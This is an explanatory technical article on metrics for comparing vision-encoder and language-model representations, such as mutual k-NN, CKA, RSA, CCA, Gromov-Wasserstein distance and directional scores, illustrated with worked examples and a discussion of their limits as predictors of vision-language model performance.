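# Measuring alignment between vision encoders and language models: the metrics, and what a high score does and does not show

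## How a vision-language model is built, and three meanings of "alignment"

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Given a photograph and a question about it, the model writes an answer. Many of these models consist of separately trained parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small module called the connector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model produces the text. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, describe this as the blueprint that most such models follow.

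The encoder learned from pictures and the language model from text, so the two may not organise the same content in the same way. Researchers have devised several scores to measure how similarly they do. Developers would like to use these scores to pick an encoder without training a full model for every candidate. What a score can show depends on which part of the model it describes, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the finished model understands the images it is given.

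### One image, from pixels to answer

LLaVA is the usual reference design. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built it from Vicuna, an open language model, and the vision encoder of CLIP, an image-and-caption model from OpenAI. A revised version, LLaVA-1.5, is still a common test bed. For example, *ViCA* (2026), a study of more efficient attention, follows its training recipe almost unchanged.

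LLaVA-1.5 scales the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch enters the encoder as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The encoder is a stack of layers, each of which updates every patch's vector, mixing in information from the other patches through attention. After many layers, the vector for a patch on a dog's ear carries information about both the ear and the dog around it. A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector, or set of vectors, that the network computes for the input at that layer. One image therefore has as many representations as the network has layers, and a score means little unless its author names the layer. Liu and colleagues tried the outputs of both the encoder's last layer and the one before it.

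Next comes the connector. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix W of learned numbers:

H = W · Z

Z holds the encoder's patch vectors and H holds the results, which have the same width (count of numbers) as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces W with a two-layer network. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, encoder vectors have 1,280 numbers and language-model vectors have 3,584, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Qwen2.5-VL's connector also shortens the sequence. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes how it joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end before mapping them, so a 336-pixel image yields 144 vectors, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5.

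These output vectors are the image tokens. They are combined in one input sequence with the text tokens, which are vectors for words and pieces of words, and the language model processes both kinds by the same rules. Its layers (28 in this Qwen model) update every vector in turn, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The last layer's vector at the final position gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

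Because a token's representation can depend only on that token and earlier ones, image tokens placed before the question have the same representations whatever the question is. If the question comes first, their representations can change with it. Liu and colleagues picked the order at random during training, so a LLaVA model accepts both. A score taken inside the language model may therefore depend on which order the experimenter chose.

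### Comparing vectors

An image produces hundreds of vectors and its caption perhaps a dozen. Comparing the whole image with the whole caption requires a single vector for each, and reducing many vectors to one is called pooling. Mean pooling averages the vectors, as *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) does with its output tokens. Averaging loses the position of each patch, except to the extent that the vectors themselves encode it. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) uses last-token pooling, which keeps only the final vector. This suits language models because only the last token can draw on all the others.

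The standard measure of likeness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result runs from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 although one is twice as long, and (3, 4) and (4, -3) have a similarity of 0. The formula needs vectors of equal width, and the result is meaningful only if both vectors use the same axes. A 1,280-number encoder vector and a 3,584-number language-model vector meet neither condition. Scores that compare the two networks directly therefore either compare patterns of similarity within each space or learn a map from one space to the other.

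### How the parts are trained

Vision encoders differ in what they learn from. CLIP trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, raising the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowering that of mismatched ones. Google's SigLIP models are trained similarly, but with a different loss function (the error that training reduces). Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, mainly by training the network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image.

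CLIP learned to match images with its own text encoder, not with the language model in LLaVA. Developers discard that text encoder and attach Vicuna, which had no part in CLIP's training. Results in use still favour caption-trained encoders. *Law of Vision Representation in MLLMs* (Yang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) reports from earlier experiments that encoders outside the CLIP family, including DINOv2, often do worse on their own, but that CLIP and DINOv2 features together do better than CLIP's alone. A model evidently needs more from its encoder than language-friendly vectors. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to correspondence, the encoder's ability to match the same point, such as a left ear, across two images.

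Joining the parts usually takes two stages. In LLaVA's stage 1, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. The input was an image with a request to describe it briefly, the target was the caption, and training raised the probability

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, earlier answer tokens)

where the product runs over the tokens xᵢ of the answer. Stage 2 kept this objective and the frozen encoder but trained the language model along with the connector, on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises. GPT-4 had written these without access to the images, from captions and lists of object positions. Stage 1 is by far the lighter of the two: in the LLaVA-1.5 set-up that Yang and colleagues used, it involves 0.298% of the trainable parameters.

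Later developers have kept the order but changed the details. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model that joins SigLIP-2 to the language model Phi-4-Reasoning. The team first trained the connector alone on 2 million samples and found that more connector-only training brought no benefit. They then trained the whole model, including the encoder, on 62.8 million samples, and added a shorter third stage for long documents, multiple images and safety. Once the encoder is trained too, a score computed on the original encoder describes a different network from the one in the finished model. Yang and colleagues limit their claims to frozen encoders because an encoder that keeps learning may take over part of the connector's job, which would make two models no longer comparable.

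### Three uses of one word

In this literature, "alignment" can mean that image and text representations resemble each other, or that they can be mapped onto each other. Yang and colleagues, for example, define cross-modal alignment as the alignment between image and text feature spaces.

"Alignment" is also a name for connector training. Liu and colleagues call their stage 1 "Pre-training for Feature Alignment", and the corresponding step in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) is the "Encoder Alignment Stage". In this sense alignment is a procedure, and it does not ensure that image tokens resemble word vectors. The training objective rewards the right caption and has no term for the distance between an image token and a word vector, so image tokens could lie far from every word vector and still give a low loss if the language model produced the right words from them.

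In AI safety, "alignment" means that a model acts as people intend or follows a set of rules. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes aligning Google's open models with the company's safety policies, which cover such things as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Aneja and colleagues use the word in two senses when describing training, with "initial alignment" of the encoder and language model in stage 1 and "safety alignment" in stage 3.

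From here on, "alignment" means resemblance between representations unless the text says otherwise.

### Where a score is taken, and what it is checked against

Before the models are joined, an experimenter can run captioned images through the encoder and the captions through the language model, then compare the two sets of vectors. This requires no further training. Measuring alignment through the connector requires stage 1 first. Yang and colleagues, for example, train a connector for each encoder, then compute the probability that the frozen language model assigns to the true caption, given the image. Inside the language model, image and text tokens have the same width and pass through the same layers, so an experimenter can compare them directly at each layer.

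All of these are internal measures. A behavioural benchmark instead asks the finished model questions about images and counts the correct answers. To test whether an internal measure predicts behaviour, researchers compute both for a set of models and correlate them. Pearson's r measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line, from -1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman's rho applies the same calculation to the rankings, so it depends only on how similarly the two measures order the models, not on the size of the gaps between them.

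Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, found that lower caption loss, the model's error in predicting held-out captions, did not reliably go with better answers to questions about pictures. Caption loss is not an alignment score, but like one, it is measured without asking the model questions. They trained small models on a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens under six schedules that differed in when image data entered training. In the models of about a billion parameters, introducing images last instead of first cut caption loss from 0.966 to 0.871, but accuracy on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about pictures, fell from 70.6% to 68.4%. Across the schedules, Spearman's rho between caption loss and MME accuracy was -0.20 at 300 million parameters and +0.20 at a billion, too weak to show a relationship with only six runs. For text, rho between held-out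 loss and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was -0.94 and -1.00 at the two sizes, so lower loss almost always went with higher accuracy.

The choice of rho matters in these data because it uses only ranks. Under the most extreme schedule, the billion-parameter model's text loss jumped from 3.16 to 5.85, and that single run would dominate a Pearson correlation. Liew and colleagues suggest that vision benchmark scores don't track caption loss because answering questions about an image also takes language skill, which the late schedules damaged.

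### Which current models have this design

Not all current open models are assembled from pretrained parts, and the terms for the different designs are inconsistent. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) classes LLaVA as late fusion, *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes it as early fusion, and Aneja and colleagues call their own model, which has the same layout, mid-fusion. This is partly because some authors use the terms for where in the network images and text meet, while others, including Liew and colleagues, use them for when in training images are introduced. It is clearer to ask whether the model has a separate vision encoder and when its language model first trained on images.

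Practice has shifted on the second point. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training a single model from scratch on interleaved images and text. Many models called "native" still have an encoder, often one trained beforehand. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) takes its encoder from the earlier Qwen3-VL and mixes images into training from the start, with multimodal tokens making up 10% to 15% of the early stages. Qwen3.5 was also trained on interleaved text, images and video. It too has an encoder, and *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes the module that maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's space. Qwen3.8-Omni is also called "native", but its developers started with a frozen language model, fitted first the adapters and then the encoders to it, and then trained everything together on about 2.5 trillion tokens.

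A few models have no pretrained encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 passes 48-by-48-pixel patches through one matrix multiplication into the language model. Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines Lab released with open weights in July 2026, uses a four-layer patch encoder.

| Model | Vision encoder | When the language model meets images | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | Pretrained SigLIP-2, later unfrozen | After text training | Aneja and colleagues |
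| Gemma 4, other sizes | Pretrained, frozen | During pre-training | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5 | Yes | During pre-training | *Ovis-Embedding* |
| Youtu-VL 2.0 | Pretrained, trained further with the rest | From the start | *Youtu-VL 2.0* |
| Kimi K3 | Trained from scratch | During pre-training | *Youtu-VL 2.0* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Trained jointly with the language model | During pre-training | *Youtu-VL 2.0* |
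| Gemma 4 12B | None | From the start | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Inkling-Small | Light patch encoder only | During training on text, images, audio and video | Harwath and colleagues |

Scoring alignment before joining requires an encoder and a language model that have not yet been trained together, as with Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and the LLaVA family. Qwen3.5 and Youtu-VL 2.0 have no text-only language model to compare with the encoder, and Gemma 4 12B has neither a text-only language model nor an encoder. Scores can still be computed inside the language model in every case. Harwath and colleagues did this for Gemma 4 12B on 797 photographs, comparing the image tokens' representations with and without a matching caption placed before them. CKA, a similarity measure that reaches 1 for a perfect match, stayed close to 1 up to about layer 12 of 48 and then fell rapidly. The early layers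 processed the image almost independently of the text, much as a separate encoder would.

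## Comparing image and text representations before the models are joined

For a test set of n captioned images, the vision encoder gives n image vectors and the language model gives n caption vectors, after pooling. Most scores that need no connector measure how closely the similarities among the image vectors match the similarities among the caption vectors.

### Why the raw vectors cannot be compared

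The vision encoder and the language model produce vectors of different widths, and a given position in a vector has no shared meaning across networks. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) points out that separately trained networks have no neuron-to-neuron alignment.

Suppose an encoder maps a photograph of a cat to (1, 0) and a photograph of a car to (0, 1), while a language model maps "a cat" to (0, 1) and "a car" to (1, 0). The cat photograph then has a cosine similarity of 0 with its own caption and 1 with the car's caption. Comparing the vectors directly therefore matches each photograph to the wrong caption, even though the cat and car vectors are at right angles in both spaces and swapping the two axes of one space would make the representations identical.

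Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, built their method on this observation, which neuroscientists had already used to compare brain areas, individuals and species. They first measure the similarity of every pair of items inside each network, then compare the two resulting tables. A table for n items has n rows and n columns however wide the vectors are, so the difference in width disappears. Paired data supply the one link between the two sides: row 5 of the image table and row 5 of the caption table describe the same item. In the notation of Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, with image xᵢ and its caption yᵢ, the tables are

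K(i, j) = f_img(xᵢ) · f_img(xⱼ)

L(i, j) = f_text(yᵢ) · f_text(yⱼ)

where f_img and f_text are the two networks and the dot marks the product used in cosine similarity. If every vector has length 1, the entries are cosine similarities.

An invented test set of four captioned photographs shows how the scores work:

- A: "a cat lies on a sofa"
- B: "a dog waits for its owner"
- C: "a red car at the kerb"
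- D: "a taxi waits for its passenger"

| Pair | Image similarity | Rank | Caption similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| AC | 0.25 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| AD | 0.10 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |
| BC | 0.15 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| BD | 0.20 | 4 | 0.70 | 1 |
| CD | 0.80 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |

Each item has a similarity of 1 with itself. The imaginary encoder groups the photographs into animals and vehicles. The imaginary language model groups the captions the same way, but less strongly. It gives B and D the highest similarity of any pair because both captions are about waiting.

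### Mutual k-NN: do the items have the same neighbours?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, sort the common scores into neighbourhood, spectral and geometric families. Mutual k-NN belongs to the neighbourhood family, and Huh and colleagues used it as their main measure. For each item, the experimenter lists the k most similar other images and the k most similar other captions, counts the items that appear on both lists, and divides by k. The score is the average over all items:

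mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_img(i) ∩ S_text(i)| / k

Here S_img(i) and S_text(i) are the two neighbour lists for item i, and the vertical bars give the number of items the lists share.

With k = 1 in the example, A's nearest neighbour is B in both spaces, and C's is D in both. B's nearest neighbour is A among the images but D among the captions, and D's nearest neighbour is C among the images but B among the captions. Two of the four items keep the same neighbour, so the score is 0.50.

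The score does not depend on the order within a list or on how far outside it a neighbour falls, so a neighbour that drops to place k + 1 counts the same as one that drops to last place. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a version that instead divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of ten with five items in common score 0.50 under the formula above and 0.33 under this version.

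Huh and colleagues set k to 10 and used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. For images they took the class token, an extra token that many encoders use to summarise the whole picture. For captions they averaged the language model's token vectors. They cut off extreme entries, scaled each vector to length 1, scored every image layer against every text layer, and kept the highest value. Keeping the highest value itself raises the score. They found no strong signal when they used only the caption's last token. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sentences and their translations inside the language model DeepSeek-V3, where averages over many tokens matched across languages better than last tokens did. The pooling choice described earlier can therefore determine whether a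 score detects any agreement.

### CKA and RSA: do the whole tables match?

CKA is a spectral score that uses every entry of both tables. The experimenter first centres K by subtracting from each entry the means of its row and column, then adding back the mean of the whole table. This gives K̄, and the same operation on L gives L̄. Centring has the same effect as subtracting the average vector from every vector. Without it, a large component shared by all the image vectors would make every entry of K high, and two tables full of high entries would look alike whatever else they contained.

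The second step multiplies the centred tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity formula again, with each table treated as one long vector, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also describes it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is called linear CKA when the table entries are plain dot products. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a version in which similarity follows a bell curve, falling with distance, and the two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

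They also showed that linear CKA can be written without the tables:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The rows of X are the centred image vectors, the rows of Y are the centred caption vectors, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every image feature and every text feature. Comparing relations between items is therefore the same calculation as comparing features across the two networks.

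In the example, the caption entry for BD is 0.70 before centring. The mean of the caption table is 0.625 for row B, 0.575 for row D and 0.55 overall, so the centred value is 0.70 − 0.625 − 0.575 + 0.55 = 0.05. The centred image entry for BD is −0.34. Multiplying each centred image entry by the matching caption entry and adding up all 16 products gives 1.55. The sums of squares for the two centred tables are 2.32 and 1.55, so the CKA is 1.55 / √(2.32 × 1.55) = 0.82.

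RSA comes from neuroscience, and Gröger and colleagues class it as geometric. The table is symmetric and its diagonal contains only self-similarities, so the experimenter keeps just the n(n−1)/2 entries below the diagonal, writes them as a list for each space, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = correlation(lower(K), lower(L))

RSA does not fix the similarity measure used inside each space or the correlation used to compare the two lists. Spearman's rho uses only the ranks in the table above. The differences in rank are 1 for AB, AC and CD, 3 for BD, and 0 for AD and BC. Their squares add up to 12, so the standard formula for six pairs gives 1 − (6 × 12)/(6 × 35) = 0.66. Pearson's r on the same twelve numbers gives 0.56, so an RSA value means little unless the correlation is reported with it.

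RSA traditionally starts from distances and CKA from dot products. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), the two are equivalent if RSA includes an extra centring step. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains why the ordinary versions also tend to rise and fall together, and shows that they can still diverge depending on the choice of items. It also cautions that a CKA value from a finite test set shows agreement only on the items in that set, unless those items are enough to determine the representation everywhere else. The same caution applies to every score discussed here.

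### Why one small test set gives 0.50, 0.66 and 0.82

The two imaginary models disagree strongly about the pair BD, mildly about AB and CD, and hardly at all about the other three pairs. The scores differ because each weights the BD disagreement differently.

Mutual k-NN depends only on the top of each neighbour list. The BD similarity of 0.70 changes the top neighbour for both B and D, so this one pair halves the score. RSA weights all six pairs equally. BD moves up three places in the ranking, three other pairs each move down one, and the bottom two stay where they were.

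CKA depends on the size of each entry and includes the diagonal. The self-similarities contribute 52% of the sum of products in the numerator. Another 44% comes from AD and BC, the pairs that are unlike in both spaces. The BD entry subtracts only about 2%, because centring has reduced the caption value to nearly zero. Most of the 0.82 therefore reflects the obvious facts that each item resembles itself and that a cat on a sofa has little in common with a taxi.

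In a realistic test set, the diagonal usually matters less because it holds only n of the n² entries, and unrelated pairs matter more because most pairs of Wikipedia images have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues gave this as their reason for comparing neighbours instead. With CKA, they had found only a weak tendency for better language models to agree more with vision models, and they doubted that a model needs the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates. They also defined CKNNA, an intermediate score that uses the CKA formula but adds up only the pairs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both spaces. When k equals the size of the test set, CKNNA is the same as CKA. The trend became clearer as they lowered k.

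Which score is better depends on the question. The neighbour count's 0.50 is the right summary of the example for whether a photograph and its caption have the same nearest neighbours, but CKA's high value is closer to the right answer for whether both models separate animals from vehicles.

### CCA: can one space be mapped onto the other?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) asks whether weighted sums of the image features can reproduce weighted sums of the text features. The experimenter looks for one set of weights w on the image features and another set v on the text features such that the two resulting lists of n numbers correlate as highly as possible:

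c₁ = max over w, v of correlation(Xw, Yv)

The next pair of weights, which must produce lists uncorrelated with the earlier ones, gives c₂. This continues up to cₚ, where p is the width of the narrower space. The score is the average of the cᵢ or of their squares.

Because the method is free to choose its weights, the score stays the same under any invertible linear map of a space, such as stretching, skewing or rotating it, and under a constant shift, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes. This can seem useful for comparing networks, because the next layer multiplies the vectors by a weight matrix and could undo any such map without changing the network's output.

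Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation when both spaces are at least as wide as the number of items. For example, if there are n items and each vector has n numbers, the representations X and Y are square matrices. If both are invertible, multiplying X by X⁻¹Y gives exactly Y, so the score is the same for both. It would also be the same for an invertible matrix of random numbers.

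The four-item example has this problem. After centring, four items can vary in only three independent directions, and both imaginary models use all three, so CCA gives exactly 1.00, even if someone shuffles the captions. Real test sets can have the same problem. For a language model with vectors of 3,584 numbers, CCA needs well over 3,584 pairs, so the thousand or so that suffice for mutual k-NN are too few. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, raised their sample from 1,000 pairs to 5,000 for CCA alone.

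A second difference from CKA concerns weighting. Each space has principal directions, which are patterns of variation across the items, ordered by how much of the variance they explain. Let uᵢ be those of the image space, with variances λᵢ, and vⱼ those of the text space, with variances μⱼ. Kornblith and colleagues showed that

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

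CCA and CKA both add up the overlaps between directions in the two representations. CCA gives a direction that explains 0.01% of the variance the same weight as the one that separates animals from vehicles. CKA weights each overlap by the variance its directions explain in both representations. Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting by noting that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions.

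"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting points and used each score to match every layer in one copy to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time. CCA was right 1.4% of the time when the correlations were averaged and 10.6% when their squares were averaged. SVCCA, a variant that first discards low-variance directions, reached 15.1% at best. With transformers, the type of network behind current language models, every score did reasonably well. The test is good evidence that CKA can identify the same layer in two similar networks, but it gives no direct evidence about comparisons between images and text, where nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond.

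### Recovering the pairing from similarities alone

The scores so far require knowing which caption describes which image, but with some known pairs, much of the remaining pairing can be recovered from the similarity tables. *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (2024) tested this with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and All-Roberta-large-v1, a text encoder trained without images. The best CKA between the two models was 0.706. A matching algorithm received 320 known image-caption pairs, plus 500 images and 500 captions in unknown order. It searched for the caption order that made the two similarity tables agree best and placed about 65% of the captions correctly, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Matching by cosine similarity between the outputs of CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together, got 97% right.

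Accuracy also depended on which layer the representations came from. With CLIP's own encoders, the same algorithm matched 29% of captions using the last layers before the final projection and 79% using the projection's output. With DINOv2 and the text encoder, accuracy rose steadily through DINOv2's layers.

### Gromov-Wasserstein distance: comparing shapes without the pairing

Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance uses no known image-caption pairs. It treats the images as one set of points and the captions as another, and measures how closely the distances within one set fit the distances within the other under the best possible matching. Li and colleagues proposed it for choosing a vision encoder without training a full model for each candidate. Their calculation has three steps.

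They first compute the angle between every two image vectors and between every two caption vectors. Next they multiply all the image distances by one number, so that the median image distance equals the median caption distance. Otherwise a difference in overall scale would look like a difference in structure. Third, they search for a coupling π, a table in which π(x, y) is the share of image x assigned to caption y. An image may be split among several captions, but every image and every caption must be fully used. The search minimises

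E(π) = Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)| π(x, y) π(x′, y′)

where d_X and d_Y are the distances within the two spaces and the sum covers every two images x and x′ and every two captions y and y′. The smallest value found is the GW distance, and a lower value means a closer match.

The search starts from an initial coupling and improves it step by step until no small change helps, but the result may not be the best coupling overall. With 1,000 image-caption pairs, the calculation took Li and colleagues about a minute on one processor, while training one full vision-language model took 68 GPU-hours.

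The four-item example shows the effect of leaving out the pairing. Suppose, for simplicity, that distance is one minus similarity, that there is no rescaling, and that each image goes to exactly one caption. Under the true pairing, the six differences between image distances and caption distances add up to 1.20. Matching the cat photograph to the taxi caption, the dog to the red car, the red car to the dog and the taxi to the cat also gives 1.20, and none of the other 22 possible matchings does better. The wrong matching scores as well as the right one because both match each close pair of images to a close pair of captions.

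Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance doesn't require each image to match its own caption. A caption may mention things the picture doesn't show, and the reverse, so they argue that forcing this match can penalise spaces that complement each other. But the pairing is also the only evidence that two similarly shaped spaces represent the same content. Shuffling the captions doesn't change the GW distance, so the usual check for chance agreement, a comparison with shuffled captions, can't be used.

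| Score | Uses the known pairing | Changes to one space that leave the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN | Yes | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, and anything else that keeps the order of neighbours |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, a constant shift of all vectors |
| RSA with Spearman's rho | Yes | Any change that keeps the order of the pairwise similarities |
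| CCA | Yes | Any invertible linear map, a constant shift of all vectors |
| GW with angles | No | Rotation, reflection, a change in the length of any vector, reordering of the items |

### What a small GW distance implies about the connector

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to want a small GW distance. The connector has to turn image vectors into vectors that suit the language model. A mapping that sends nearby images to nearby points is easier to learn than one that tears neighbours apart. Their theorem limits how much tearing the best mapping needs:

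L ≤ 1 + (2ρ + GW∞) / r

The symbols have these meanings:

- g*, the mapping that L describes, is the best possible mapping from image vectors to text vectors, the one with the smallest expected distance between its output for an image and the vector of that image's caption.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of g*, the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between any two images in the test set.
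- GW∞ is a worst-case form of GW distance. For a given matching, take the largest difference between an image distance and the corresponding caption distance. GW∞ is that largest difference under the matching that makes it as small as possible.
- ρ is the largest distance between g*(x) and the caption vector that this same matching assigns to image x.
- r is the smallest distance between two different images in the matching.

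To prove the bound, suppose the matching assigns captions y and y′ to images x and x′. The outputs g*(x) and g*(x′) each lie within ρ of their captions, so they are at most d_Y(y, y′) + 2ρ apart. By the definition of GW∞, d_Y(y, y′) is at most d_X(x, x′) + GW∞. Dividing the distance between the outputs by d_X(x, x′), which is at least r, gives the bound.

With r = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and GW∞ = 0.3, the best mapping stretches distances by a factor of at most 2. Reducing GW∞ to 0.1 lowers this limit to 1.6. If GW∞ stays at 0.3 but the test set contains two near-identical photographs that reduce r to 0.05, the limit rises to 11, even though the models are the same.

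The theorem gives only indirect support for using GW distance. It sets an upper limit, so a large GW distance doesn't prove that the best mapping is rough. It also concerns the worst-case GW∞, while Li and colleagues compute an average over the coupling, which can be small even when a few pairs fit very badly. Finally, ρ measures the error of g* against the captions that the matching chose. If the matching sends the cat to the taxi caption, a mapping that correctly sends the cat to its own caption has a large ρ, and the limit becomes loose. The theorem makes it plausible that pairs with similar shapes are easier to connect, but only experiments can show whether the computed score identifies such pairs.

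### Scores that separate the two directions

Mutual k-NN, CKA, RSA and CCA give the same value whichever space comes first, so they cannot show that one space contains all the information in the other plus more. Acevedo and colleagues illustrate this with the parabola y = x², where x determines y but a positive y has two possible values of x. A caption and a photograph could be related in the same asymmetric way.

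The Spectral Alignment Score (SAS), which Gambetti, Soares, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Alignment*, introduced for medical images and reports, gives one value for each direction. Starting from the images, the experimenter finds the main axes along which the image vectors vary and the variance λₖ along each. The experimenter then projects both the image vectors and the text vectors onto these axes and computes the correlation cₖ between the two along axis k. The score is the average correlation, ignoring sign and weighted by the image variance:

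S(image→text) = Σₖ λₖ |cₖ| / Σₖ λₖ

Only the axes with the largest variance are used, which in the main experiments means the top 10%. Starting from the main axes of the text gives S(text→image). The SAS is the mean of S(image→text) and S(text→image), and the difference Δ = S(image→text) − S(text→image) measures the imbalance between them.

In an invented example with two axes, the image vectors have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the text vectors have the reverse. Images and text correlate at 0.9 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, with no other correlations between them. If both axes count, S(image→text) is (9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/10 = 0.82 and S(text→image) is 0.18. The scores differ because the correlation is strong along the axis where the images vary most and weak along the axis where the text varies most. Linear CKA for the same data is 0.09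 in either order, which indicates weak overall agreement but doesn't show this asymmetry.

Gambetti and colleagues applied the score to 13 general-purpose CLIP-type models. On two sets of everyday photographs, Δ averaged −0.008, which is not significantly different from zero. On two sets of medical images with reports, it averaged +0.049, a significant difference. CKA also fell, from 0.46 to 0.20. Because CKA is symmetric, it could show that agreement was worse on medical data, but not that it was uneven.

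A positive Δ means that the text follows the images' main axes better than the images follow the text's, so the unmatched variation lies mostly on the text side. This is a narrower conclusion than the paper's explanation, that medical images hold richer structure than the reports can recover. It fits another of the paper's suggestions, that radiology reports contain templates and set phrases with no consistent visual counterpart.

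SAS was also most predictive on the medical data. Across 26 combinations of model and medical dataset, it correlated with success at retrieving reports from images and images from reports at a Spearman's rho of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for CKA. Part of this probably comes from pooling two datasets, since retrieval failed almost completely on one of them. If every result on one dataset ranked above every result on the other in both SAS and retrieval success, rho would be about 0.75 even if the order within each dataset were random. On everyday photographs the correlation was −0.54, which Gambetti and colleagues attribute to models changing rank between the two photograph sets.

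SAS has a more basic limitation when the vision encoder and language model were trained separately. It needs vectors of equal width and, because it projects text onto the axes of the images, it needs both models to use the same coordinates. CLIP's two encoders meet these conditions because they were trained together. Gambetti and colleagues list the score as unaffected by a rotation of either space, but by the formula it stays the same only if both spaces rotate together. For separately trained models, the score would depend on arbitrary axes, the same problem that rules out direct cosine similarity.

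The Information Imbalance, which Acevedo and colleagues used, also has a direction but works from ranks inside each space, so it can compare any two models. For each item, the experimenter finds its nearest neighbour in space X and looks up that neighbour's rank in space Y, where rank 1 is the closest. With n items,

Δ(X→Y) = 2/(n−1) × average rank in Y of the nearest neighbour in X

A value near 0 means that neighbours in X are also neighbours in Y, and a value near 1 means that X gives no information about Y. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that rotation and uniform scaling do not change the measure, as with CKA.

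To check that Δ detects direction, Acevedo and colleagues generated 2,500 random vectors X and made each Y by multiplying X by a matrix that discarded some of its content, then adding noise. Δ(X→Y) was clearly lower than Δ(Y→X), as expected when Y has lost content. CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap reflected how much content survived, but not whether X or Y had lost it.

Acevedo and colleagues then compared DeepSeek-V3's representations of captions with DINOv2's representations of the matching photographs. The imbalance was at best about 0.10 from captions to photographs and about 0.30 from photographs to captions. This means that if you take a captioned photograph and find the caption nearest to its own, the photograph belonging to that caption is on average about 5% of the way down the list of photographs ordered by similarity to the first. In the other direction, the caption belonging to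 the nearest photograph is about 15% of the way down the list of captions. The captions therefore predicted the photographs better than the photographs predicted the captions, but the comparison was uneven because each "caption" was five human descriptions joined together, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters to DINOv2's roughly 300 million. Acevedo and colleagues leave open whether model size, training or the nature of images and language causes the gap. CLIP's two encoders reached about 0.25 and were more even between the directions, which they suggest may result from training the two together.

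## Chance, model size and test data in the raw scores

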